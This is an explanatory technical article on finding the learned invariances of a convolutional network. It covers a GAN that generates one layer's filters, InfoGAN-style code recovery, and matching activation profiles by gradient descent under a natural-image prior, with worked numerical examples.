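# Finding what a trained convolutional network ignores by matching activation profiles under a natural-image prior

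## What it means for an image network to be invariant

A convolutional neural network turns an image into an answer, such as the name of the object in it, through a chain of simple arithmetic steps whose numbers are learned from examples. Many different images lead to the same answer. For example, a photograph of a dog usually keeps the label "dog" after someone brightens it a little, although every pixel has changed. An invariance is a change to the input that leaves a stated quantity the same, and a trained network has many that nobody wrote into it. *Parametrizing filters of a CNN with a GAN* (Kilcher, Bécigneul and Hofmann, 2017) proposes making some of them visible by swapping the weights of one layer for altered ones, then searching for a second image that restores the layer's original response.

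### From pixels to activations

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, one per pixel. In the common 8-bit format, as Birchfield (2026) explains in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, the numbers run from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue. Writing the numbers out row after row turns the image into one long vector, x. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a point in 784-dimensional space.

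A convolutional layer applies filters, which are small arrays of learned weights, to this grid. It places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, and adds up the products, usually with a constant called the bias. Then it moves the filter along and repeats. For example, applying the filter (−1, 1) to a row of five pixels, 0, 0, 255, 255, 0, gives 0, 255, 0 and −255 at the four positions. The result is a large positive number where the row goes from dark to bright and a large negative number where it goes from bright to dark.

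The next step is usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves 0, 255, 0, 0. Max-pooling usually follows, keeping only the largest number in each small window. With windows of two, the result is 255, 0. The numbers a layer outputs are called its activations. These two still record a dark-to-bright edge somewhere on the left, but its exact position and the edge on the right are lost.

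Real layers have many filters, which together form the layer's filter bank. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) examined a network trained on 1.2 million photographs. Its first convolutional layer has 96 filters, each covering an 11-by-11-pixel window, and its second has 256. Later layers apply the same operations to the activations of earlier ones, and the last layer produces a score for each possible label.

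### Layer invariance and output invariance

*Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks* (Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, 2018) defines invariance as F(x) = F(x + Δx), where Δx is the change to the image x. It uses "robust" for the looser case where the two values differ by no more than some small ε. The equivalence set of x is the set of all inputs that F maps to the same value as x.

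If F is everything up to and including some layer, the condition describes layer invariance, meaning that the layer's activations stay exactly the same. If F is the network's final answer, it describes output invariance, which is weaker. Layer invariance implies output invariance, but not vice versa. The implication holds because the later layers compute only from that layer's activations. In networks with shortcut connections that carry information around the layer, the shortcut values would also have to match.

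Behrmann and colleagues give an example of layer invariance. They trained a plain network on MNIST whose first layer has 100 neurons, each taking a weighted sum of all 784 pixels and applying ReLU. They then altered an image of a "3" until it looked like a "6", and again until it looked like a "4", without changing any of the 100 first-layer activations. Later layers receive only these activations, so the network must give all three images the same label. They consider a network with such an invariance flawed because the change in the image ought to matter.

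A decent classifier shows output invariance when a handwritten 7 is moved two pixels to the right. The first layer's activations shift too, so the list of their values changes, but the classifier still labels the image "7".

### A layer with two pixels

A simple example is an image with two pixels and a layer with one filter, (2, 1). The layer computes 2x₁ + x₂, which equals 3 for the images (1, 1), (0, 3) and (1.5, 0). Later layers receive only this 3, so they cannot recover which image produced it.

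These images lie on a line with direction (1, −2), so each unit added to the first pixel is matched by two units subtracted from the second. The filter's response to that direction is 2 − 2 = 0. The set of all directions to which a linear map W responds with zero is its null space. *Catch-Only-One* (2025) states that if δ lies in the null space, then W(x + δ) = Wx. The null space depends only on the filter, so the same δ works from any starting image. The equivalence set of (1, 1) is therefore the whole line 2x₁ + x₂ = 3 if pixels may take any value. If brightness cannot fall below zero, only the segment from (0, 3) to (1.5, 0) consists of possible images. The point (2, −1) also gives 3, but it is not a possible image because its second pixel is negative.

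A second filter, (1, 2), gives 3, 6 and 1.5 for the three images, so adding it to the bank lets the layer separate them. Two independent filters on two pixels leave no null space. In general, the dimension of the null space is the number of inputs minus the number of independent outputs, so the network with 784 pixels and 100 neurons has at least 684 independent directions that change none of its weighted sums.

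The same count applies to large networks in use. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024) computed it for vision transformers in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*. These image networks first cut the picture into square patches and multiply each patch by the same fixed matrix. A small model with patches of 32 by 32 pixels turns the 3,072 numbers in each patch into 384, leaving a null space of 2,688 dimensions. A larger model with 8 by 8 patches turns 192 numbers into 768 and has no null space. When a model had a null space, they could add clearly visible noise from it to a photograph without changing the prediction.

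ReLU adds another source of invariance because it maps zero and every negative input to 0, so only a positive output determines its input (*An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, 2022). With a bias of −4, the two-pixel filter produces −1 for all three images, and ReLU turns this into 0. Every other image with 2x₁ + x₂ below 4 also gives 0, so the equivalence set grows from a line to a region.

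Each positive activation thus gives an equation about the image, while each zero gives only an inequality. Behrmann and colleagues tested the effect of this in a first layer of 3,500 neurons, far more than the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Where 784 or more neurons were positive, they take the activations to determine the input. Where fewer than 723 were positive, the set of matching inputs was infinitely large (again allowing any pixel values). Between those counts, both cases occurred. So a wide layer can be invertible for one image but not for another, and the inverse of a layer is generally a set of images.

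### Built-in and learned invariance

Convolutional networks have some invariance by design. Because one filter slides over the whole image, moving an object moves its activations by a corresponding amount. This is called equivariance, whereas invariance would mean that the activations did not change at all. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, describe how repeated pooling turns equivariance into invariance by reducing the activations to a single vector, which contains no positions and so no longer depends on where the object was.

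In practice pooling works less well than that, because it usually keeps one value per window and then jumps to the next window, starting from a fixed place. *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives the example of the signal 0, 1, 2, 3, …, where keeping the maximum of each pair gives 1, 3, 5 and so on. If the signal shifts by one step, the pairs fall differently and give 2, 4, 6, which is not a shifted copy of the first list. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found the effect in accuracy as well, with peaks where the shift matched the pooling step and dips in between.

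Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, tested how much of a network's translation invariance comes from its design. They trained seven networks on small objects that always sat at the left edge of a large black canvas, then showed the same objects elsewhere. All the networks had reached at least 95% accuracy at the trained location. When trained from random weights, AlexNet and VGG16 fell to chance on the full canvas, and only DenseNet-121 did consistently well on most of the data sets. Networks first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, did better in every case. Biscione and Bowers suspected that this was due to the random cropping used in ImageNet training, which shows the same object in many positions. Pretraining on simple objects scattered over the canvas often had a similar effect. Much of translation invariance,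 the textbook example of a built-in invariance, therefore seems to be learned.

Other invariances aren't designed at all. For example, nobody specifies how far a 4 may lean or how thick its strokes may be before the label changes. Training sets these limits through the weights, and the only way to find them is to examine the trained network. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis et al., 2018) did this for single units. In early layers of VGG-19, it found some units that responded almost equally to a striped pattern wherever the stripes fell, and others that tolerated small local warping. The corresponding layers of ResNet-50, another standard network, behaved differently.

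Testing a list of candidate transformations, such as rotation, shift and blur, can only reveal invariances that the list's author thought of. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports that the image changes a network's units tolerate are often too complex to capture in a verbal label. This is the main reason to use a search that starts from the network and produces images.

### Running a network backwards

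Inversion is such a search. Given the activations Φ(x₀) that an image x₀ produces, it looks for an image x that produces the same ones by minimizing the squared difference ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖². The usual method is gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the error, then adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces it. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the network's weights, which stay fixed during inversion.

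For the two-pixel layer, the target is 3 and the error is (2x₁ + x₂ − 3)². At the black image (0, 0), the gradient is (−12, −6), so one step of size 0.1 leads to (1.2, 0.6), whose activation is exactly 3. A step of the same size from (0, 2) leads to (0.4, 2.2), which also gives 3. Neither result is the original image (1, 1). The search only moves along the direction of the filter, so the result keeps the starting image's component in the null space.

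Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, introduced the technique with a tiny network that converted spelling to sound, three characters at a time. It had learned seven words, including "can", "war" and "won". Williams fixed the weights, set a speech sound as the target, and adjusted the input characters over about fifty rounds, so that the network in effect spelled words from their sounds. The first sounds often left the vowel ambiguous, but in every such trial the correct letter was clearly the strongest candidate once the next sound was added. Williams also recognised that the problem is underdetermined. One remedy was to seek the solution nearest to a given starting point.

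According to Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999) in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, Linden and Kindermann (1989) arrived at the same method independently in *Inversion of multilayer nets*. Linden and Kindermann pointed out that the result depends on where the search starts, and they recommended inversion as a way to examine what a network does. Soon after, Rossen noted in *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks* that adding any null-space vector to one solution gives another.

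Mahendran and Vedaldi applied the idea to large convolutional networks and made use of the lack of a unique answer. They ran the search several times for one photograph, got different pictures that were all practically equivalent for the network, and inferred its invariances from the differences between them. Their searches included a penalty that favours natural-looking images. When they weakened it considerably, the activations still matched very well, but the results hardly resembled photographs.

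### Generators and the question of 2017

To describe an invariance, rather than just collect matched images, one would like a few adjustable numbers that move an image through its equivalence set. Kilcher and colleagues looked for such numbers with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator, G, turns a vector of random numbers, the latent code z, into an artificial example, G(z). The discriminator, D, estimates the probability that an example is real rather than artificial. Training adjusts D to raise the average of log D(x) over real examples plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over artificial ones, and adjusts G to lower the second average. If training goes well, G's outputs come to resemble the real examples. Similar codes usually give similar outputs, so gradually changing one coordinate of z usually changes the output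 gradually.

Most GANs generate images, but Kilcher and colleagues used one to generate filters for a trained convolutional network, which they demonstrated on MNIST digits. They objected that designers who build invariance into a network nearly always choose simple transformations such as shifts and rotations, while a trained network may have learned much richer ones. They asked which invariances a trained network has learned and how to extract and parameterize them.

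## Generating a layer's filters from latent codes

To answer this question, *Parametrizing filters of a CNN with a GAN* starts with the filters rather than the images. A filter generator, G, turns a latent code z into a complete filter bank, G(z), which replaces the bank of one trained layer. All other layers keep their trained weights. A small change to z slightly changes the filter bank, and the method relies on such changes corresponding to changes in the image.

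### Why changing filters can stand in for changing images

At each position, a filter's response is the inner product of the image patch x and the filter w (the sum of their entry-by-entry products), written ⟨x, w⟩. Let g be a linear transformation that preserves the length of every vector, such as a rotation or a reordering of the pixels. It then preserves inner products too, because ⟨a, b⟩ follows from the lengths of a, b and a + b. Applying g⁻¹, which undoes g, to both vectors therefore gives

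⟨x, g·w⟩ = ⟨g⁻¹·x, w⟩

The transformed filter gives the same response to the original patch as the original filter gives to the patch after the inverse transformation. In the two-pixel example, suppose g swaps the two entries. The filter (2, 1) becomes (1, 2), which gives 6 for the image (0, 3). The original filter also gives 6 for the swapped image (3, 0).

*Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity* (Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues, 2013) builds a theory of visual recognition on this identity. A system that has seen an object only once has no record of how that object looks when moved or enlarged. But the system can store many transformed versions of its filters, learned earlier from other objects. Combining the responses of all these versions gives a number that stays the same when the object is transformed. For example, the responses of the filters (2,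 1) and (1, 2) add up to 9 whether the input is (0, 3) or (3, 0).

*Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks* (Mallat, 2016) extended the idea to trained networks. In its framework, a layer's filters include transformed copies of one another, such as the rotated edge detectors common in first layers, and the next layer averages over the copies. Bécigneul made a similar point in *On the effect of pooling on the geometry of representations* (2017), a few months before co-authoring the filter-generator paper. If training produces a set of filters that some unknown group of transformations maps to itself, the next layer's sum over channels will pool over that group without being designed to. A trained filter bank may therefore contain traces of the invariances the network has learned, which is the reason for modelling it.

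The identity is exact for one filter at one position. When the filter slides, the positions of the responses also change. Reversing the edge filter (−1, 1) gives (1, −1), which turns the row 0, 0, 255, 255, 0 into 0, −255, 0, 255. The original filter applied to the mirrored row, 0, 255, 255, 0, 0, gives 255, 0, −255, 0, which is the same four numbers in reverse order.

Many filter changes don't preserve length either. For any linear change A, ⟨x, A·w⟩ = ⟨Aᵀ·x, w⟩, where the transpose Aᵀ equals the inverse of A only if A preserves length. Doubling a filter, for instance, has the same effect as doubling the image's brightness, not halving it. Anselmi and colleagues extend their identity to changes of scale by dividing each inner product by the lengths of the two vectors.

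Altering an image to reproduce the effect of changed filters is harder for a whole bank than for one filter, because the same altered image has to match every filter's change at once. Two pixels and three independently altered filters give three equations in two unknowns, which usually have no exact solution. In a deeper layer, the input consists of earlier activations rather than pixels, and only some combinations of activations can come from an image. The identity therefore motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that every generated bank has an image counterpart, and Kilcher and colleagues have to search for one by gradient descent.

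The changes that G learns also need not form a group. In a group, combining any two transformations gives another member, and every member has an inverse. G's training requires neither property of the step from one code to another. Mallat notes that training works directly on filters, and calls the groups behind them a "mathematical ghost" that nobody computes. He adds that a deformation can preserve the class of one handwritten digit but change the class of another. A generator without group structure can describe such irregular changes. The theory of Anselmi and colleagues extends to some transformations that form no group, such as changes of facial expression, but it then gives only approximate invariance for a class of similar images, and only if the filters' responses are close to zero outside a limited range of the transformation.

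### Why the discriminator receives activations

Kilcher and colleagues rejected the obvious way to train G, which is to train a GAN on the layer's real filters, because a layer has far too few of them. Even the 256 filters in the second layer of the photograph network described earlier would be a tiny training set, and if a whole filter bank counts as one example, the trained network supplies only one. The generator would reproduce its examples instead of learning their underlying structure.

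Later work suggests that the worry was justified and that more examples might not have removed it. In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined four methods that train generative models on the saved weights of whole networks, one of which used millions of networks. Nearly all the generated networks closely resembled particular training examples. For HyperDiffusion, whose networks represent three-dimensional shapes, 94.4% of the generated networks lay within a distance of 10 of some training example, while no two training examples were closer than 50. For three of the four methods, adding random noise to trained weights gave an equally good combination of novelty and performance. The fourth did better than noise, but its results looked like averages of its training examples. These methods used autoencoders and diffusion models rather than GANs, so the comparison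 with a filter GAN is indirect.

Kilcher and colleagues avoid the shortage by giving the discriminator D the activations that filters produce instead of the filters themselves. The activation profile a(x|z) is the set of activations that image x produces at the chosen layer when the filters G(z), generated from code z, replace the layer's own. D's real examples are activations from the layer's original filters, and its artificial examples are the profiles a(x|z). Each training image supplies a real example, so MNIST provides 60,000.

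D can detect a bad filter from its activations alone. If G replaces the edge filter (−1, 1) with (−0.9, 1.1), the row 0, 0, 255, 255, 0 gives 0, 280.5, 51 and −229.5. The original filter cannot produce 280.5 from pixels between 0 and 255, so D can use this value to identify the activations as artificial. The error signal can also travel back to G, because a convolution's output depends linearly on its weights. Gradient descent uses the derivatives of D's output with respect to the activations, of the activations with respect to the filter weights, and of the filter weights with respect to G's parameters.

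The GAN objective from the previous section becomes

V(D, G) = E[log D(real activations of x)] + E[log(1 − D(a(x|z)))]

where E stands for an average, over images in the first term and over images and codes in the second. D is adjusted to increase V and G to decrease it. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out what this game achieves when both networks are flexible enough. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs p_real/(p_real + p_G), where p_real and p_G are the probability densities of real and generated examples. With that discriminator in place, V reaches its lowest value, −log 4, only if the two distributions are identical, and D then outputs ½ for everything.

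G can reach this optimum by ignoring z and always returning the layer's real filters, because the generated activations then have exactly the real distribution. An ordinary image GAN that produced the same picture for every code would fail, because D could learn to recognize that picture. Goodfellow and colleagues warn of this kind of collapse as a training failure. In the filter GAN, the input images provide all the variety needed in the activations, so a generator with a single output can be optimal under the GAN objective. Training D on activations instead of filters gives it enough data but doesn't stop G from copying the original filters.

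### Making the filters depend on the code

Kilcher and colleagues use a third network, Q, to prevent G from returning the same filters for every code. Q receives the activations a(x|z) and estimates the code z. If the filters did not vary with z, the activations would contain no information about z, and Q's estimates would be no better than chance.

The idea comes from Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, who faced the same problem with generated images. A standard GAN allows the generator to ignore its code. InfoGAN adds a reward for mutual information, which measures how much an observation reduces uncertainty about the code. In the notation used here,

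I(z; a) = H(z) − H(z|a)

where H(z) is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the code before anyone observes the activations a, and H(z|a) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If z and a are independent, the mutual information is zero.

Computing H(z|a) requires P(z|a), the probability of each code given the activations. That would mean weighing up every code and image that could have produced them. Chen and colleagues therefore substitute an approximation Q(z|a), which a neural network supplies. Since −H(z|a) is the average of log P(z|a), the mutual information splits into

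I(z; a) = H(z) + E[log Q(z|a)] + E[KL(P(·|a) ‖ Q(·|a))]

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two coincide, so dropping it leaves a lower bound:

L = H(z) + E[log Q(z|a)] ≤ I(z; a)

Training G and Q to increase L raises a lower bound on the true mutual information, and the bound tightens as Q improves. The full objective minimizes V(D, G) − λL over G and Q while maximizing it over D, where λ weights the information term.

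Chen and colleagues tested the bound on MNIST with a code that took ten equally likely values. The code's entropy, which is the maximum of L, is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). With the extra term, L quickly reached this maximum. In an ordinary GAN with a Q network trained alongside it, the images contained little information about the code. When Chen and colleagues added two continuous codes, one came to control the digits' slant and the other their width, without labels for either property.

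For continuous codes, the bound turns into something simpler. Let Q output a single vector, Q(a), and treat it as the centre of a Gaussian distribution with a fixed variance σ² in every direction. The logarithm of that Gaussian is

log Q(z|a) = −‖z − Q(a)‖²/(2σ²) + constant

H(z) is also constant, because the distribution of codes never changes, so maximizing L means minimizing the squared distance between the true code and Q's estimate. The square comes from the Gaussian form of Q, although Kilcher and colleagues derive this result from their choice of independent Gaussian codes. Chen and colleagues used a Gaussian Q with codes drawn uniformly from −1 to 1.

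Gaussian codes make the error easy to interpret. For a coordinate with variance 1, an average squared error of e implies at least ½ ln(1/e) nats of information about that coordinate. If Q always outputs zero, e is 1 and this lower bound is zero. An error of 0.01 gives a lower bound of 2.30 nats, the amount needed to distinguish ten equally likely codes.

### One round of training

Algorithm 1 in the paper by Kilcher and colleagues trains D, G and Q together while the image classifier stays fixed.

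1. Draw m random codes, z₁ to zₘ, and have G produce a filter bank for each.
2. Draw m training images, x₁ to xₘ.
3. Pass every image through the classifier up to the chosen layer. Apply the layer's real filters to get the real activations, and apply G(zᵢ) to image xᵢ to get aᵢ = a(xᵢ|zᵢ).
4. Give both kinds of activations to D, which estimates whether each is real. Q estimates zᵢ from aᵢ.
5. Adjust D to raise the average of log D(real activations of xᵢ) + log(1 − D(aᵢ)).
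6. Adjust G to lower the average of log(1 − D(aᵢ)) + λ‖zᵢ − Q(aᵢ)‖².
7. Adjust Q to lower the average of λ‖zᵢ − Q(aᵢ)‖².

D and Q share all their layers except the last, so Q adds little computation. G and Q are both trained to reduce the squared error, G by making the codes easier to recover and Q by getting better at recovering them. G and D are trained against each other.

The procedure never uses the images' labels. D receives the activations without the image, so it can only assess whether they would be plausible for some image, not whether a generated bank responds to a particular image as the real bank would.

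Step 3 pairs each bank with just one image per round, and D assesses the resulting activations one at a time, so it never receives a set of activations known to come from the same bank. If one bank gave every image the same peculiarity, and that peculiarity were common enough in real data, D could not detect the repetition.

### The tension between D and Q

D keeps the activations realistic, and Q keeps the filters from being the same for every code. These goals conflict if each generated bank must be a faithful substitute for the original, because Q can recover z only if the activations differ from code to code. But D's objective concerns only the mixture of activations over all codes.

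The conflict has an exact form. Mutual information also equals the average KL divergence between the activations produced under one code and those produced under all codes together:

I(z; a) = average over z of KL(p(a|z) ‖ p_G(a))

When the GAN objective is at its optimum, p_G equals p_real, so the mutual information is the average divergence of a single bank's activations from the real ones. Giving Q more information then requires moving individual banks further from the real distribution while their mixture still matches it. If every bank reproduced the real distribution, the activations would give Q no information about the code.

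Suppose, for example, that half the digits in a data set have thin strokes and half have thick ones, and that the layer below has two channels, with values (1, 0) for a thin digit and (0, 1) for a thick one. The real filters copy both channels. Under code A, the filters write the sum of the two channels into the "thick" output and zero into the "thin" output, so the later layers receive the values for a thick digit every time. Code B gives every digit the values for a thin one. The table adds a code C, which swaps the channels.

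| Filter bank | Output for a thin digit | Output for a thick digit | Share of "thick" outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real filters | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 50% |
| Code A | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 100% |
| Code B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0% |
| A and B, equally often | (0, 1) or (1, 0) | (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 50% |
| Code C | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 50% |

A generator that uses A and B equally often satisfies both objectives completely. Its outputs have the right proportion of thick and thin, so D can't do better than ½. Q can identify the code from any single output, which yields ln 2 (about 0.69) nats, the maximum for two codes. But neither bank reproduces the real distribution, and each destroys the information about stroke width that the real layer passes on.

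Most codes would vary stroke width by degrees, and the same problem then appears as a limit on variance. The total variance of any feature of the activations is the variance of its average between codes plus its average variance within a code. Suppose real stroke width has a variance of 1 and changing the code shifts the average width with a variance of 0.36. For the mixture to match the real data, the variance within a code must average 0.64. The generated filters would have to suppress part of the natural variation between images to offset the variation the code adds. A generator that only made every digit a little thicker or thinner than its natural width would produce too wide a spread, and D could detect it.

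Code C swaps the channels, which preserves length, so changing the filters this way is equivalent to changing the input. The swap also leaves the proportion of thick and thin outputs at 50%. Q therefore can't distinguish code C from the real filters, and the information term would not reward a generator that alternated between them. The same holds for any transformation that leaves the overall distribution of the layer's inputs unchanged. Such symmetries of the data are the cleanest examples in the theory of Anselmi and colleagues, but the training objective does not reward G for finding them.

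This difficulty did not arise for Chen and colleagues, who generated images. An InfoGAN generator works as intended if one value of a code produces only sevens, because a single value need not reproduce the whole data set. But a filter bank is supposed to replace a layer that has to process every digit.

How serious the conflict is depends on how G encodes z. Mutual information measures whether a difference is detectable, and even a tiny difference can be. Activations are precise numbers, so G might encode z as small changes that Q can detect but that hardly affect the later layers. The banks could then all work well, although the codes might describe nothing of interest. The balance also depends on λ. Chen and colleagues typically set it below 1 for continuous codes. Kilcher and colleagues do not give their value, but they did check the generated filters' accuracy and variety after training.

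Testing the generated networks on the task itself is another way to keep a weight generator useful. In *Generating Neural Networks with Neural Networks*, Deutsch (2018) trained a generator to balance accuracy and diversity. Accuracy is a property of each generated network, so a filter bank that made every digit unreadable would count against the generator even if the mixture looked right. The diversity measure had to account for trivial changes, such as reordering a layer's neurons and adjusting the next layer to match, which alters the weights but not what the network computes. In the filter GAN, the next layer stays fixed and D receives the channels in a set order, so reordering the filters would usually give D activations with the wrong statistics in each channel.

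## Matching an activation profile by gradient descent

After training, G generates filter banks for one layer of the classifier, and the rest of the method works on one image at a time. Kilcher and colleagues record the layer's response to a digit x under one generated bank. They then change the bank slightly and search for another image that produces the same response. If the change applies a length-preserving transformation g to each filter w, the image g·x produces that response, because ⟨g·x, g·w⟩ = ⟨x, w⟩.

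### From one code to a grid of images

An activation profile, a(x|z), lists the layer's activation at each position in each channel, so it can be long. For example, a 5 × 5 filter fits at 24 × 24 positions in a 28 × 28 digit image, so the profile for 32 such filters has 18,432 numbers.

The procedure has five steps.

1. Pick an image x and a code z, and record the profile a(x|z) as the target.
2. Choose two coordinates of the code at random and vary them over a regular grid of values from −ξ to ξ, leaving the other coordinates alone. Each grid point k gives a code z_k and a filter bank G(z_k).
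3. For each z_k, set up the objective ‖a(x'|z_k) − a(x|z)‖² + Ψ(x'), where x' is the image to be found and Ψ is the natural-image prior, a penalty on images that lack the statistics of photographs.
4. Start at x' = x and adjust the pixels by gradient descent until the objective stops falling. All weights stay fixed.
5. Arrange the resulting images in an array, ordered by the two coordinates.

Every cell has the same target and differs only in the filters applied to x'. Both profiles in the objective come from generated banks, so the search does not use the layer's original filters.

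Kilcher and colleagues describe the grid as a neighbourhood of z, but in their formula the two coordinates run from −ξ to ξ. Taken literally, this replaces z's values in those two coordinates with zeros in the middle code. For codes with variance 1 in each coordinate, the middle code would be 1.25 away from z on average, and its filters would differ from the ones that produced the target. They label the middle cell the original sample in the captions, which makes more sense if the values from −ξ to ξ are offsets added to z. The middle code is then z itself, and x already matches the target there.

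The two coordinates have no special meaning. The codes come from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in all directions, and the squared error that trains Q is also the same in all directions. Rotating the code space and adjusting G and Q to match would therefore not change the training objective. A grid is a random slice through the generated filter banks, and retraining could change the slice's orientation.

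### Recovering a rotation

Suppose the code is a single angle z, in radians, and the bank has two filters, (cos z, sin z) and (−sin z, cos z). Increasing z turns both filters by the same angle. At z = 0 the filters are (1, 0) and (0, 1). They copy the two pixels, so the image x = (1, 0) has the profile (1, 0).

When z changes to 0.1, the filters become roughly (0.995, 0.0998) and (−0.0998, 0.995), and x produces (0.995, −0.0998) instead of (1, 0). With a step size of 0.1 and no prior, each step of gradient descent removes a fifth of the remaining distance. The first step leads from (1, 0) to about (0.999, 0.020), and the search converges to (0.995, 0.0998), whose profile is exactly (1, 0). This is x rotated by 0.1 radians, so the search finds the right transformation without a list of candidates.

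The result depends on having both filters. With only (cos z, sin z), x produces 0.995 at z = 0.1, and the target is 1. The rotated image would still match perfectly, but descent can only move along the one filter. It closes the 0.005 gap and stops at about (1.005, 0.0005), so the image hardly changes even though the filter has turned as far as before.

Adding a prior also changes the result. One simple penalty is Ψ(x') = 0.1‖x'‖², which favours dark images. With both filters, which preserve length, the objective equals ‖x' − r‖² + 0.1‖x'‖², where r is the rotated image. Its minimum is at r/1.1. The search returns (0.905, 0.091) at z = 0.1 and (0.909, 0) at z = 0, where the filters are unchanged. The prior shrinks every cell of the grid, including the centre one, by the same factor of 1.1.

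### The effect of a small change to the code

Real filter banks have no such tidy formula, but for small changes a linear approximation gives the matched image directly. Write δz for the change in the code and δx for the change in the image. Let Jₓ be the matrix of derivatives of the profile with respect to the pixels, and J_z the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the code, both taken at x and z. Then

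a(x + δx | z + δz) ≈ a(x|z) + Jₓδx + J_zδz

The target is a(x|z), so the mismatch is approximately Jₓδx + J_zδz. The penalty is approximately Ψ(x) + gᵀδx + ½δxᵀHδx, where g is its gradient at x and H its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. At the minimum, the derivative of the whole objective with respect to δx must be zero:

2Jₓᵀ(Jₓδx + J_zδz) + g + Hδx = 0

Solving for δx gives

δx = −(2JₓᵀJₓ + H)⁻¹(2JₓᵀJ_zδz + g)

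provided that the matrix has an inverse. *Differentiable Implicit Layers* (2020) proves a general rule of the same form. When a parameter of a minimization problem changes, the minimum moves by minus the inverse Hessian of the objective times its mixed second derivative. Without a prior, x is already a minimum at the code z, and the general rule gives exactly the formula above. With a prior, x is usually not a minimum even before the code changes, which is why g appears.

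In the rotation example, Jₓ is the identity matrix and J_z is (0, −1). Without a prior, the formula predicts δx = (0, 0.1), which gives a matched image of (1, 0.1). The exact match is (0.995, 0.0998). With the penalty on bright images, g is (0.2, 0) and H is 0.2 times the identity, so the predicted image becomes (0.909, 0.091), while the exact one is (0.905, 0.091). With the single filter, J_z is zero and the formula predicts no change. The small change that descent made comes from the curvature of the cosine, which a linear approximation leaves out.

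A grid changes two coordinates of the code, by amounts α and β. Because δz enters the formula linearly, each cell is approximately

x' ≈ x + c + αu + βv

where c = −(2JₓᵀJₓ + H)⁻¹g, and u and v are the image changes per unit of each coordinate. A small grid is thus nearly a flat plane spanned by two image directions. However many cells it has, it contains about as much information as three pictures: the centre, u and v. Smooth progress from one cell to the next is what the formula gives for any differentiable generator, whether or not the directions mean anything.

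The centre cell, x + c, shows the effect of the prior alone, since neither α nor β contributes there. Subtracting this cell from the others, rather than subtracting x, removes the shared shift c and leaves the effect of the code. A reader can also test how flat a grid is by averaging two cells on opposite sides of the centre and equally far from it. If the grid is flat, the average should match the centre image.

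The formula can also be used to compute a small grid without a separate search for each cell. *On Differentiating Parameterized Argmin and Argmax Problems with Application to Bi-level Optimization* (2016) points out that the large matrix needs to be inverted only once and can be reused for every parameter. For MNIST this matrix is 784 by 784, and an ordinary computer can invert it in a fraction of a second. Comparing such a grid with one from full gradient descent would separate the layer's local behaviour from the effects of the longer search.

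None of this guarantees a good match, because the set of inputs that produce a given output of a ReLU layer can be empty, as *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) explains. Suppose two filters both read the first pixel with weight 1, and the new code raises the second weight to 1.2. For a pixel of brightness 1, the target is (1, 1), but the new bank can only produce pairs of the form (x, 1.2x). The least-squares solution is a brightness of 0.902, which gives (0.902, 1.082). In the linear formula, the part of J_zδz that no image change can reproduce remains as mismatch. This part can be large because the profile has 18,432 numbers and only 784 pixels can be adjusted.

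The size of the remaining mismatch therefore matters for every cell. Mahendran and Vedaldi reported it for their inversions as a percentage of the average distance between the codes of different photographs, and it rarely exceeded 20%. Kilcher and colleagues give no such figure, so readers can't tell from their grids which cells restore the original response and which only approximate it.

### Which changes the search can make

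Without the prior, the gradient of the squared mismatch is 2Jₓᵀr, where r is the mismatch. If n is any direction in the null space of Jₓ, then Jₓn = 0, so the inner product of n with the gradient, 2⟨r, Jₓn⟩, is also zero. The linearised search therefore never moves along n, just as the two-pixel inversion kept the starting image's null-space component.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, derive the same fact for linear regression with more unknowns than data points. Their unknowns are a model's weights rather than an image's pixels, but the algebra is identical. It follows that gradient descent ends at the exact solution closest to where it began.

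The result also extends to nonlinear problems. Here α and β are lower and upper bounds on the singular values of the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives), which measure how much it stretches changes that affect its outputs. If these bounds hold in a large enough neighbourhood of the start, and the Jacobian doesn't vary too much there, gradient descent reaches an exact solution after travelling at most 4β/α times the distance to the nearest one. The condition on α requires all the outputs to be independently adjustable, which rules out profiles with more numbers than the image has pixels.

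A lower bound on the distance holds more generally. Any exact match must be at least ‖r₀‖/β from x, where r₀ is the initial mismatch. In the rotation example, β is 1 and the initial mismatch has length 0.09996, which equals the distance from x to the rotated image. For the single filter, the initial mismatch is 0.005 and the search moves the image by 0.005.

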